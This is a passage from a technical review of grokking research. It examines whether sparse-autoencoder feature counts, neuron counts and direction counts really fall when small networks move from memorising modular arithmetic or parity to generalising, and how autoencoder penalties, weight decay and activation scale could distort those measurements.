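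This possibility is difficult to assess because Bereska and colleagues do not give the autoencoder's settings for the grokking run. Elsewhere they usually use a penalty weight of 0.1 and four latents per neuron, which would mean 192 latents here. They do not confirm that they used these values, and at least one of their defaults cannot have applied, because it requires activations from 10,000 test samples, over three times the number of pairs that exist. They also do not say whether they trained a new autoencoder at each checkpoint, or whether they measured F on training pairs, held-out pairs or both.

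The most important omission is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the autoencoder's output is from the activations it is meant to match. Bereska and colleagues warn that poor reconstruction can lower F. If the autoencoder captured the generalising network less completely than the memorising one, F could fall even if the network used as many features as before.

In one network that grokked, one measure of the feature count, F, fell at about the time the claim predicts. This result makes the claim worth testing properly, but it is not enough to attribute the fall to the generalising solution. F does not measure per-input sparsity, so the result is evidence only about the feature count.

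### Sorting and reversing sequences

The same paper contains indirect evidence about per-input sparsity, from networks that did not grok. Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. They compiled two programs, one that reversed sequences of up to five digits and one that sorted them. They then compressed the compiled transformers' activations into fewer and fewer dimensions, and also trained transformers of matching shapes from scratch.

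In both the compiled and the trained networks, F settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal network started with 45 dimensions, many more than it needed. Once compression had reduced the number of dimensions to F, further compression lowered F along with it, and accuracy eventually collapsed.

This supports F better than the correlation in the grokking run does, because here F matched a limit on what the networks could do. The autoencoder settings for these networks are also known (100 latents and a penalty weight of 0.1).

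Bereska and colleagues suggest that the sorting and reversal networks use most of their features on every input. They infer this from the failure to compress the networks further, because superposition works only when features are rarely active together. They did not report how many features were active per input, although they could easily have counted them from the autoencoders' activations. If they are right, a compact solution to an algorithmic task can be dense on each input, as the wave solution to modular addition is.

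*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that dense latents, which are active on many inputs, often reflect real structure in language models. This suggests that they need not be a fault of the autoencoder. When the researchers removed the directions that these latents covered and trained new autoencoders, fewer dense latents appeared. If the training of the autoencoder had caused the dense latents, the new autoencoders would probably have produced them again.

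Dense activations make F harder to compare across a grokking run. Bereska and colleagues say that F is less accurate under certain conditions, including dense activation patterns with complex interactions. A memorising network might have many features that each fire on a few inputs, which suits a sparse autoencoder, while the generalising network that replaces it might have a few features that fire on nearly every input. F would then be least reliable after the transition, and part of the measured change could come from the autoencoder fitting the new solution less well.

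### Latents the network can do without

Even an autoencoder that reproduces the activations well may learn features that have little to do with how the network gets its answers. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, tested this on another form of modular addition. Each input is a sequence of 32 tokens with up to six markers, each followed by a number. The network has to add the marked numbers modulo 8 or 16 and ignore everything else.

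Xu trained autoencoders on the transformers' intermediate activations and found that typically only three to five of several hundred latents correlated strongly with task variables, such as the number of markers or their positions. Setting these latents to zero barely lowered accuracy. The largest drop came early in training, when accuracy was still low, and the effect was negligible in the middle and late stages.

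Xu concludes that the latents capture bookkeeping around the task, while the addition is spread over directions that the autoencoder does not separate. In a similar test, removing any one of the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their network made the loss much worse. If Xu's conclusion also holds for networks that grok, F could change with the bookkeeping while the part of the network that does the addition stays the same.

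That conclusion goes further than the ablations support. Xu removed only the latents that tracked the chosen task variables, so the addition may depend on some of the several hundred others. The network may also hold the same information in several latents, in which case removing a few would do little damage even if it normally used them. The transformers did not show delayed generalisation, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of useful latents falls when a network groks. The "low-dimensional" in the title refers to the three or four directions that account for 90% of the variation in the attention weights over training, not to the latents.

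A stronger test would take checkpoints from before and after the onset of grokking, remove latents at each in order of their effect on accuracy, and count how many the network needs. Neither Xu nor Bereska and colleagues did this, so F may have fallen because the network lost features it was no longer using.

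## Can the autoencoder's own penalty produce the fall?

The autoencoders that Bereska and colleagues use to count features have a penalty on activation. If a network's activations shrink while it groks, this penalty can remove features from the count even though the network still uses all of them.

### What the penalty does to one feature

Training the autoencoder minimises

$$\|x-x'\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

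where x is the list of activations in the network's layer, x′ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $z_i$ is the activation of latent i. The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the total activation of the latents, multiplied by the penalty weight λ.

The effect is easiest to work out for an orthonormal dictionary, in which the latents' directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The loss then splits into a separate part for each latent. For a feature of strength a, that part is

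$$(a-z)^2+\lambda z$$

Its slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. A latent cannot be negative, so if a is smaller than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. Together,

$$z=\max(0,\;a-\lambda/2)$$

Every feature loses λ/2, however strong it is, and any feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. A ReLU autoencoder can apply this rule exactly by giving each latent a bias of −λ/2. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) described a ReLU with a bias as this kind of shrinking function.

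The rule assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise, an autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every direction. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* notes that fixing the lengths prevents this. Bereska and colleagues don't mention fixing them, but they use the same weights to compute the latents and to reconstruct the network's activations. This makes the rescaling harder, because lengthening a direction also increases its latent's activation.

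Trained autoencoders do lose activation strength in this way. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pointed out that the L1 penalty makes them systematically underestimate how active features are. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured the effect by fixing the set of active latents and adjusting only their strengths to improve the reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model and found that the strengths rose by 22.5%, while they hardly changed in an autoencoder without the penalty.

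The penalty subtracts from activations, so it takes a larger fraction from weak features than from strong ones. The appendix of the paper by Bereska and colleagues contains a different formula, which reduces to z = a/λ for an orthonormal dictionary. If it were right, λ and the overall scale of the activations would cancel out of the features' shares, and F could not depend on either. But with λ = 0.1, it gives a feature of strength 0.5 an activation of 5, which is ten times too large to reconstruct the feature.

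### Halving the activations

Suppose a network has ten features, each active on a tenth of the inputs and never together. One has a strength of 0.5 and the other nine have a strength of 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the autoencoder subtracts 0.05 from each, which leaves 0.45 for the strong feature and 0.05 for each weak one. The strong feature now has half of the total activation and each weak one has an eighteenth, so

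$$F=\exp\left(\tfrac12\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln 18\right)=\sqrt{36}=6$$

If we now halve all the activations, the strong feature has a strength of 0.25 and its latent an activation of 0.20. The weak features have a strength of 0.05, exactly the amount the penalty subtracts, so their latents are zero and F is 1. In a ReLU network, doubling the outgoing weights would keep the outputs the same. Without the penalty, F would be about 7.9 both before and after the halving.

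| Scale of the activations | Strong feature's latent | Each weak feature's latent | F with λ = 0.1 | F without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.025 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.0 | 7.9 |

F falls faster and faster as the scale decreases, so a gradual change in scale can produce a fall that looks abrupt. Doubling the activations causes the opposite error, raising F to 7.2. Halving them also changes per-input sparsity, from one active latent on every input to none on nine inputs in ten.

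The example is extreme because nine features reach the threshold at the same moment. If their strengths varied, they would disappear one by one. The error also requires features of unequal strength, since ten equally strong features would give an F of 10 at every scale until they vanished together.

The same argument works for any dictionary with directions of fixed length. Multiply the network's activations and the latents by a constant c. The squared error grows by a factor of c², but the penalty grows only by c, so the loss becomes

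$$c^2\left(\|x-x'\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i|z_i|\right)$$

Halving the activations at a fixed λ is therefore equivalent to keeping them the same and doubling λ.

Experiments that vary λ therefore give an estimate of the effect's size. Bal trained autoencoders on a toy model that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions. On the same activations, an average of 7.9 latents were active per input at λ = 0.03, and 4.4 at λ = 0.1. With λ fixed at 0.03, shrinking the activations to 30% of their size should produce the same fall. These are per-input counts, not values of F, and both were too high. The toy model represented 22 features well, each present on 5% of inputs, so an average input contained only about 1.1 of them.

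### Do activations shrink when a network groks?

There is more evidence about weights than about activations. The usual measure is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), the norm overshoots while the network memorises, and the network groks as weight decay brings the norm down. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a clear delay between memorising and generalising, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. The paper conjectures that the transition happens when the norm reaches 30% to 50% of its value at memorisation.

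A fall of that size could matter a lot. In the network on which Bereska and colleagues measured grokking, each number passes through two sets of weights before it reaches the hidden neurons. If every weight shrank to half its size, the signals entering those neurons would shrink to a quarter, and if every weight shrank to 30%, they would shrink to 9%. At a fixed λ, that would be roughly like making the penalty four to eleven times stronger. But weights don't shrink evenly during grokking. The weights that store individual examples can disappear while those that carry the rule grow, so the activations may shrink much less.

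In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay generalised while their weight norm rose continuously. If the activations grew as well, the penalty would raise F, so a fall in F could not be due to shrinkage. Measuring F in such a network would be a good test of the claim, but no one appears to have done it.

Bereska and colleagues do not report the size of the activations in their grokking run. Their weight decay may have been too weak to shrink anything much, depending on the training algorithm. The autoencoder's penalty could have produced the drop in F, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

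### What the robustness tests cover

Bereska and colleagues tested F more thoroughly on other networks. They trained 100 toy models, each of which compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, and varied how often the features were active. A toy model's weights show how its features are arranged, so they could calculate F directly and compare it with the value from an autoencoder with 40 latents and λ = 0.1. The two values had a correlation of 0.94.

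This is good evidence that the autoencoder can distinguish networks with more features from networks with fewer, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the networks' activations differ in scale. Every toy model had to reproduce inputs between 0 and 1, so feature strengths had roughly the same range in all of them. A network that groks has no such restriction on its hidden layer. Bereska and colleagues criticise an older measure because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes it, but F with a fixed penalty has a similar weakness.

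They also tested whether F depends on dictionary size. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on a version of sparse parity with three tasks of four bits each, then varied the number of latents from 32 to 1,024 and λ from 0.01 to 10. With λ at 0.1 or above, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01, F kept growing across every size they tried, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into finer pieces. With λ at 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

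The plateau suggests that dictionary size isn't driving the result, but it doesn't rule out an effect of activation scale. In the example with ten features, an eleventh latent doesn't help the autoencoder, so F stays at 6 however large the dictionary is. After the activations halve, F stays at 1 instead. F has therefore fallen by a factor of six with no change in the features, despite a plateau at both scales.

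Measuring every checkpoint with identical settings, as Bereska and colleagues recommend, doesn't solve the scale problem either. When the scale changes between checkpoints, the same λ is effectively a different setting at each one.

### Splitting and missing features

Lowering λ until the threshold hardly matters doesn't solve the problem either, because a weak penalty allows more feature splitting. Circular features, such as the frequencies in modular addition, are prone to splitting. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 autoencoders on points from a single circle. The loss kept falling until the autoencoders had dozens of latents, then levelled off.

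However, the effect depends on the geometry. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders that Michaud and colleagues trained did not divide up the shape in this way, and the loss levelled off early. A hidden layer that adds a wave for a to a wave for b may be closer to this case, because the sum of two points on a circle can lie at any distance from the centre between zero, if the points are opposite, and twice the radius, if they coincide. An autoencoder may therefore split the circles in such a layer less than experiments on a clean circle suggest.

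A single direction can take up two latents, because latents cannot be negative and a direction whose value can be positive or negative needs one for each sign. Sun and colleagues found many such opposite pairs among the dense latents of language models. The ten directions that a network uses to solve addition modulo 113 represent waves, which take both signs, so they could appear as 20 latents.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that the features an autoencoder finds are not a standard set of units. If so, a count of 30 features has meaning only relative to the autoencoder that produced it. A change in the count can still be informative, but only if the autoencoder divides the memorising and generalising solutions equally finely. That is a strong assumption, because the memorising solution is a lookup table and the generalising solution is a set of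 circles.

Autoencoders can also miss features altogether. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They tested four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequently active.

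If a memorising network has many features that each fire on only a few inputs, an autoencoder is likely to miss a large share of them. F before grokking would then be too low, which could make the fall in F look too small. So autoencoder errors don't all favour the claim that the count falls. None of the four designs in this test used the L1 penalty, so it is unclear how far the numbers apply to Bereska and colleagues' autoencoders.

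Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones on the language model Gemma 2 2B. One version, in which every direction had to stay close to its random starting point, explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder of the same design. In another design, the nearly random version scored 0.88 for the interpretability of its latents, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

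A similar baseline would be useful for grokking. If F fell just as sharply when measured with random directions, the drop would not depend on having learned the right features, and something simpler, such as a change of scale, might explain it. But the results from Gemma may not carry over to small networks, because with 73,728 latents some random directions are bound to resemble something meaningful. This is less likely with the few hundred latents of an autoencoder for a small arithmetic network.

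### Why TopK does not measure per-input sparsity

A TopK autoencoder avoids the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each input, sets the others to zero, and trains only on reconstruction error. If the activations halve in size, it should learn the same solution at half the scale, so smaller activations alone would not lower F.

In a TopK autoencoder, k sets the number of active latents per input, so the autoencoder cannot show whether that number changes. In Bal's toy model, setting k to 4, 6, 9 and 13 gave averages of 4.00, 6.00, 8.99 and 12.92 active latents, although an average input contained only about one well-represented feature. If a memoriser had one active unit per input and a generaliser had ten, an autoencoder with k = 4 would probably have about four active latents for both.

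The choice of k also affects which features the autoencoder finds, so it can affect F. With k = 4, Bal's autoencoders found directions matching all 22 well-represented features, but with k = 13 they matched only 11% of them. If the number of active features changes as a network groks, the same k may suit one solution and not the other.

BatchTopK is a version that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others, but the researcher still sets the average. To measure per-input sparsity with either method, one could instead find the smallest k that reaches a given reconstruction quality at each checkpoint. A fall in that k would mean the network's activations had become sparser on each input.

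### Controls for a grokking study

The simplest control is to normalise the activations, for example by dividing them at each checkpoint by their average length. This removes changes in overall scale but not in relative strength. If a few features grow while the rest stay the same, normalising shrinks the rest, and the penalty may then remove them.

Another control is to adjust λ at each checkpoint so that the autoencoder always leaves the same fraction of the activations unexplained. In the ten-feature example, the autoencoder fails to reproduce 7% of the squared activation at the original scale and 29% after the halving, which would be a clear warning. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.05 brings the error back to 7% and F back to 6. Matching the error still doesn't guarantee a fair count, since Korznikov and colleagues' four designs reached the same explained variance but recovered very different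 numbers of features.

Using one dictionary for all checkpoints would stop the units from changing between measurements. The closest existing work is *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. It used crosscoders, which describe two models with one shared set of latents but give each latent a separate direction in each model. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty identified 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most of these were at least partly artefacts. In some cases the feature was merely weaker in the original model, and the penalty had pushed its direction there to zero. In others, different latents represented the same feature in the original model. Training with BatchTopK instead largely solved both problems, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adopted it for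 that reason.

A shared dictionary with an L1 penalty could produce the same error when comparing a network before and after grokking. Minder and colleagues developed a check for this error. For each latent that seems to exist in only one model, they calculate how much of its direction best fits each model's activations. If the ratio of the two values is close to zero, the feature is specific to one model, and if it is close to one, both models have it equally. In a grokking network, the same check would show whether the features missing from F had gone or had only become weaker.

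Clamping the weight norm during training also limits the change of scale. Truong did this with some networks, and the effective rank of their first layer still fell after they had generalised. Effective rank does not depend on overall scale, so the clamp matters less for it than it would for F.

Networks trained on random labels would again serve as negative controls. Mehendale and Chopra used them that way, but measured their weights without autoencoders.

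| Control | What it would rule out | Main weakness | Use in grokking studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised activations | A change in overall scale | Relative strengths can still change | None known with autoencoders |
| Sweep of λ | Dependence on one penalty weight | Low values split features, high values suppress them | Bereska and colleagues, but not reported for the grokking run |
| Matched reconstruction error | A worse fit to one of the solutions | The autoencoder can still miss most features | None known |
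| One shared dictionary | Units that change between checkpoints | An L1 penalty can still remove weak features | None known |
| Random labels | An effect of training time or weight decay alone | The networks may not memorise fully | Mehendale and Chopra, without autoencoders |

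## Studies that count neurons through training

Counting neurons directly avoids the distortion that an autoencoder's penalty can introduce. The claim that a network relies on fewer neurons after it groks goes back to Merrill and colleagues, who counted neurons on a sparse parity task in 2023. Later studies looked for the same change on modular addition and a physics task.

### Six or eight neurons for parity

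Merrill and colleagues trained five networks with 1,000 hidden neurons each on the (40,3) task, using new training strings and starting weights each time. They tracked the smallest subnetwork that gave the same predictions as the full network. When test accuracy jumped, this subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude. It ended at six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two.

The researchers then traced these neurons back through training. Until shortly before the transition, their weights were on average about as large as those of the other neurons. Then they grew rapidly, while most of the rest decayed towards zero. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly at first and later died out. After the transition, the six or eight neurons could reproduce the network's test predictions on their own, and the remaining neurons became worse at reproducing them.

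Weight decay can only shrink weights, so the training data must have caused a few neurons to grow. This growth alone can also lower the neuron count by widening the margin, but Merrill and colleagues attribute the fall in the count directly to weight decay.

Their loss function makes this plausible. It is exactly zero for any training string whose output is on the correct side by at least 1. Once every string meets this condition, only weight decay still changes the weights. If they applied it in the usual way, it removed 0.1% of each weight per step, so an unused neuron's weights would halve in about 700 steps.

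Merrill and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the experiment with a tenth of the weight decay, and with four relevant entries instead of three. However, they report no run without weight decay and no network that memorised the strings but never generalised. Their experiment is good evidence that the count falls when this network groks, but it cannot show whether the count would fall without weight decay.

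The final networks were compact but not minimal. Besides the solution with eight neurons, Merrill and colleagues constructed one with six, and they speculate that the trained networks use variants of these two. A reviewer of their paper found a solution with only four. Let X be the sum of the three relevant entries, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and let σ be the ReLU. Then

$$f = 1 + 2\,\sigma(X-1) - \sigma(X+1) - \sigma(-X-1)$$

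equals −1, 1, −1 and 1 for the four values of X, which is the product of the three entries each time. (The constant 1 takes up a neuron because the output layer has no bias.) None of the five networks appears to have found this solution. That isn't surprising, since weight decay penalises the size of the weights and not the number of neurons.

The pruning rule would also have given the wrong neuron count for this solution. It ranks neurons by their incoming weights, so it would have deleted the constant neuron first, because that neuron has a bias but no incoming weights. Deleting it would have changed the predictions.

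The three constructions also differ in per-input sparsity. Averaged over the eight equally likely combinations of the relevant entries, the solutions with fewer neurons have more of them active at once:

| Solution | Neurons in total | Average number active on one string |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per combination | 8 | 1 |
| Some neurons respond to several combinations | 6 | 1.25 |
| Based on the sum X | 4 | 1.75 |

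Merrill and colleagues measured only how many neurons the network needs in total, so their result is evidence about the feature count and not about per-input sparsity.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) also studies sparse parity, but in a network with built-in sparsity. One mechanism adjusts each neuron's threshold to push the neuron towards being active on 12% of inputs, and another can keep only the largest 35% of the network's connections. Of the seven mechanisms that Leon tested, these two helped generalisation most. This suggests that sparsity can help a network generalise, but a neuron count from such a network partly reflects the sparsity built into it.

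### Inactive neurons in modular addition

Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, tracked the percentage of inactive neurons in a network with 256 ReLU neurons. They trained it on half of the input pairs for addition modulo 53, with a weight decay of 1.

Their accounts of the result conflict. In the section on neuron activity, they write that the percentage of inactive neurons falls rapidly while the network memorises and rises as training continues, and in the introduction, that an increase in inactive neurons can predict grokking. But in the abstract and conclusion, they write that inactive neurons decrease as the network generalises. The figure doesn't show the order of events because, according to its caption, it gives accuracy as a function of the percentage of inactive neurons, not of training time.

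The account in which the percentage of inactive neurons falls and then rises is probably right, because it is more detailed. It includes the observation that stronger weight decay makes the percentage reach its minimum sooner and shortens the delay before grokking. The abstract could still be correct in one sense, if fewer neurons were inactive at generalisation than at the start of training, but Salah and Yevick give no percentages in the text to check this. If the percentage does fall and then rise, the generalising network has fewer active neurons than it had at the end of memorisation, but it may have more than it had before training.

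They also don't state a threshold, or say whether an "inactive" neuron is one that does not activate on any input or one that does not activate on a typical input. The first meaning would make the count evidence about the number of features, and the second would make it evidence about per-input sparsity.

Earlier reports don't show a consistent direction either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) cites one in which the share of inactive neurons levelled off before grokking and another in which it rose before the test loss got worse.

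Salah and Yevick attribute the later rise partly to symmetries that the network learns from the task and partly to weight decay. Stronger decay changes the timing, which supports the weight decay explanation, but they report no run without decay that could separate the two causes.

### Small weights in the Ising model

The Ising model represents magnetism as a grid of spins that each point up or down, with lower energy when neighbouring spins point the same way. Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, trained a network to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy ranges. The network had four hidden layers of 48 ReLU neurons, and its starting weights were seven times the usual size, which delays generalisation. Test accuracy eventually rose to about 83% with weight decay but stayed at about 55% without it.

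Hutchison and Yevick report that a substantial fraction of the neurons became inactive between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, as the network grokked, while many weights approached zero. The evidence is stronger for the weights than for the neurons. They drew diagrams of the network's connections at four points in training, but they plotted the fraction of weights smaller than 0.01 rather than the number of inactive neurons. This fraction increased with depth, and the network's structure changed little after it generalised.

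A fixed cut-off of 0.01 makes it hard to compare networks with different starting weights. By default, the software they used draws such a layer's starting weights from a range of about −0.14 to 0.14, so about 7% start below the cut-off in magnitude. With starting weights seven times as large, about 1% do.

They also trained a network without weight decay. Its sparsity did not change, and it did not grok. This does not show that sparsification is necessary for grokking, because the network also had starting weights of the usual size. That change alone suppressed grokking in their other runs, even with weight decay. The absence of grokking is also ambiguous, since a network that does not grok may have failed to generalise or may have generalised without a delay.

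Even a run that changed only the weight decay could not have shown whether sparsification or grokking depends on the other. If both disappear when the decay is removed, one may depend on the other, or each may depend separately on the decay.

Their experiments with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, are more informative. Training and test accuracy rose at roughly the same time, so these networks did not grok. The number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant, though dropout discourages a network from relying on a few neurons. Still, the networks generalised without becoming sparser, which is hard to reconcile with Hutchison and Yevick's conclusion that a network must be sufficiently sparse to classify unseen grids precisely.

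### Separating memorising neurons from generalising ones

If memorising and generalising use different neurons, we should be able to count each group separately. Doshi and colleagues come closest to this in their experiments with wrong labels. They trained their main networks, which had 500 neurons, on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97. Their pruning tests showed that neurons with periodic weights supported generalisation, while the others stored the wrong labels.

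Doshi and colleagues found that a network trained without weight decay could generalise and still keep its memorising neurons. With enough weight decay, the memorising neurons disappeared almost entirely. Weight decay converted them into generalising neurons rather than simply making them inactive, so the number of neurons in the generalising solution went up.

With regularisation, the networks first reached high accuracy on both the training and the test data. They stopped reproducing the wrong labels only later, when their training accuracy fell from 100% to about the share of labels that were correct. Losing the memorising neurons cannot have enabled these networks to generalise, because it happened afterwards. The order could be different on clean data, which has no wrong labels to keep the memorising neurons in use.

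Doshi and colleagues also measured how many neurons a network needs to generalise. They trained networks with 500 to 10,000 neurons and removed the least periodic ones for as long as the network still generalised. Wider networks needed more neurons, although the number grew more slowly than the width. A count from one width therefore cannot be taken as the size of the solution to modular addition.

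In networks with little or no weight decay, some of the removed neurons memorised and also cancelled small errors in the outputs of the periodic neurons. Removing them changed the loss but had little effect on accuracy, so a count of necessary neurons based on accuracy leaves them out.

The division into two groups becomes less clear when more labels are wrong. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% wrong labels. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights brought test accuracy close to 100% even at 80% wrong labels, so the network had learned the rule although its answers did not show it. Removing whole neurons helped much less. Liu and Lu conclude that the generalising structure is spread across many neurons, which also take part in memorisation. If so, a neuron can belong to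 both solutions, and counting whole neurons cannot separate the two.

### The same solution on 154 or 254 neurons

The most detailed neuron counts come from *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a first hidden layer of 256 neurons. The researchers calculated an effective number of neurons by applying the participation ratio to the sizes of the neurons' outgoing weights. In five runs with their standard training recipe, this number was about 255 at epoch 100, when the networks had memorised their training data. It had fallen to between 151 and 172 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and changed little after that.

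This network used fewer neurons once it grokked, but the fall depended on how the training recipe handled weight decay. The optimiser, Adam, keeps its steps about the same size even when the gradient is tiny. The standard recipe included weight decay in that gradient, so when a neuron received little signal from the data, Adam still took full-sized steps that mostly shrank the neuron's weights.

When the researchers gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, the network ended with about 254 effective neurons instead of 154. Adjusting only each neuron's weight decay to match its gradient had the same effect. Both kinds of network used waves to add numbers, although test accuracy was slightly lower with equal gradients (97.6% compared with 99.8%).

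Outgoing weights can change without changing what a network computes, so the researchers also removed each neuron in turn and recorded the effect on the correct output. By this measure, the standard network used the equivalent of 42% of the layer, and the network with equal gradients used 80%.

When the researchers switched a network that had already grokked to equal gradients, the effective number of neurons also changed, rising from 60% of the layer to over 95% within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The generalising solution evidently does not determine how many neurons implement it.

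Pruning doesn't give a fixed number of neurons either. In layers of 2,048 neurons, the researchers compared two ways of pruning while keeping test accuracy at 95%. One deletes neurons in order of weight size, much like Merrill and colleagues' rule, but ranks them by their outgoing weights. The other, greedy pruning, searches for the neurons whose removal harms the network least.

| Training | Neurons left after pruning by weight size (average) | Neurons left after greedy pruning |
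|---|---|---|
| Standard | 143 | 33 to 98 |
| Equal gradients | 1,692 | 138 to 229 |

Equal gradients also spread the solution to sparse parity over more neurons, though in a setting where generalisation was not delayed. The number of neurons that Merrill and colleagues found, six or eight, may therefore depend on their training method as well as the task.

### Thresholds, dead neurons and missing controls

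Several of these counts depend on a cut-off for counting a neuron as active. Setting the cut-off to zero would not solve the problem, because a neuron that weight decay has shrunk to almost nothing still fires weakly on some inputs and would count as active. Measuring the effect of removing each neuron avoids this but takes more compute at every checkpoint.

Dead neurons can make up a large part of a layer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* examined a network with a quadratic activation in which about 47% of the neurons had input weights within 0.0001 of zero. Excluding these neurons did not change accuracy, but including them lowered a correlation that measures how well the neurons' waves fit together from above 0.999 to 0.940. Averaging over the whole layer can therefore make a growing number of dead neurons look like a change in the working ones.

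| Study | What it counted | Cut-off | Run without weight decay | Count in a network that only memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | Neurons needed to reproduce the predictions | Full agreement on 100 strings | No | No |
| Salah and Yevick | Inactive neurons | Not stated | No | No |
| Hutchison and Yevick | Weights close to zero | 0.01 | Yes, but with different starting weights | Unclear |
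| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | Effective neurons, from outgoing weights | None | Yes, with a different optimiser | No |

The exception in the last row used Nero, an optimiser that fixes the size of each neuron's incoming weights, so the researchers trained without weight decay. The network still grokked, and it ended with about 252 effective neurons out of 256. Nero also scales each neuron's gradient separately, so the lack of weight decay may not be the only reason the neurons stayed in use. But the result shows that a network can grok while nearly all of its neurons continue to contribute.

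Weight decay does not always reduce the number of neurons either, since the networks with equal gradients also had it. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay separately from the gradient, the effective number of neurons was about 91% of the layer. The effect depends on how the decay compares with the training signal each neuron receives, so knowing that a study used weight decay is not enough to interpret its count.

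None of these studies has a clear negative control, although *Grokking Can Be Steered* includes networks that could serve as one. Under several learning rules, its networks memorised the training data but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. The researchers left these networks out of the neuron counts. They would be an imperfect control because they learned by different rules from the networks that grokked, but counting their neurons could still show whether the effective number falls in a network that never generalises.

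## Studies that count directions and rank

A network can spread one feature over many neurons. Suppose a layer mixes the ten waves of modular addition across all 512 neurons. Every neuron fires, so counting the active neurons gives 512, but the layer's activations vary along only ten directions.

Mehendale and Chopra found that individual neurons can be arbitrary in practice, because two networks can learn nearly the same representation along different axes. They took two networks that had learned addition modulo 97 from different random starting points and passed the hidden activations of one to the last layer of the other. Only 1% of the answers were right, no better than chance. When they first rotated the activations to fit the second network, 96% were right. Rotating a representation can change how many neurons are active, but not how many directions it uses.

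The drawback is that features in superposition share directions, so a direction count can be lower than the true number of features.

Soon after grokking was discovered, researchers reported that the number of directions falls. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) describes a small model trained to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. The study measured the effective dimension of the model's features, which is the exponential of the entropy of the directions' shares of the variance. Averaged over about 1,000 random starting points, the effective dimension dropped sharply just before the test error reached zero. It also depended on the training penalty and was lowest under an L1 penalty.

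In single runs, some models reached zero test error with no visible structure in their features, and others developed a simple structure while their test error was still high. Žunkovič and Ilievski concluded that the drop in test error and the appearance of simple structure occur together on average but not in every run.

### Two networks and two counts

The most thorough study of directions is by Mehendale and Chopra, from October 2026. They trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 97. One was a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional activations and a block of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the pairs for 25,000 steps with a weight decay of 1.0. They used cross-entropy loss, which mainly rewards scoring the correct answer above the others. Of the 30 transformers trained with these settings, 29 grokked and one memorised without generalising. Six more, trained with a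 weaker decay of 0.1 or 0.3, also only memorised.

The other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without attention. It had 128 hidden neurons that square their input and trained on 35% of the pairs for 100,000 steps. Its loss was the squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96. All 15 main MLPs grokked.

To count directions, they ranked those of a weight matrix by singular value, kept the k strongest, deleted the rest and left the other weights alone. If f is the network's list of outputs on the test inputs and $f_k$ the list after the deletion, the two counts are

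$$d_{\text{acc}}=\min\{k:\ \text{accuracy of } f_k \ge 0.99\times\text{accuracy of } f\}$$

$$d_{\text{out}}=\min\{k:\ \|f_k-f\|\le 0.1\,\|f\|\}$$

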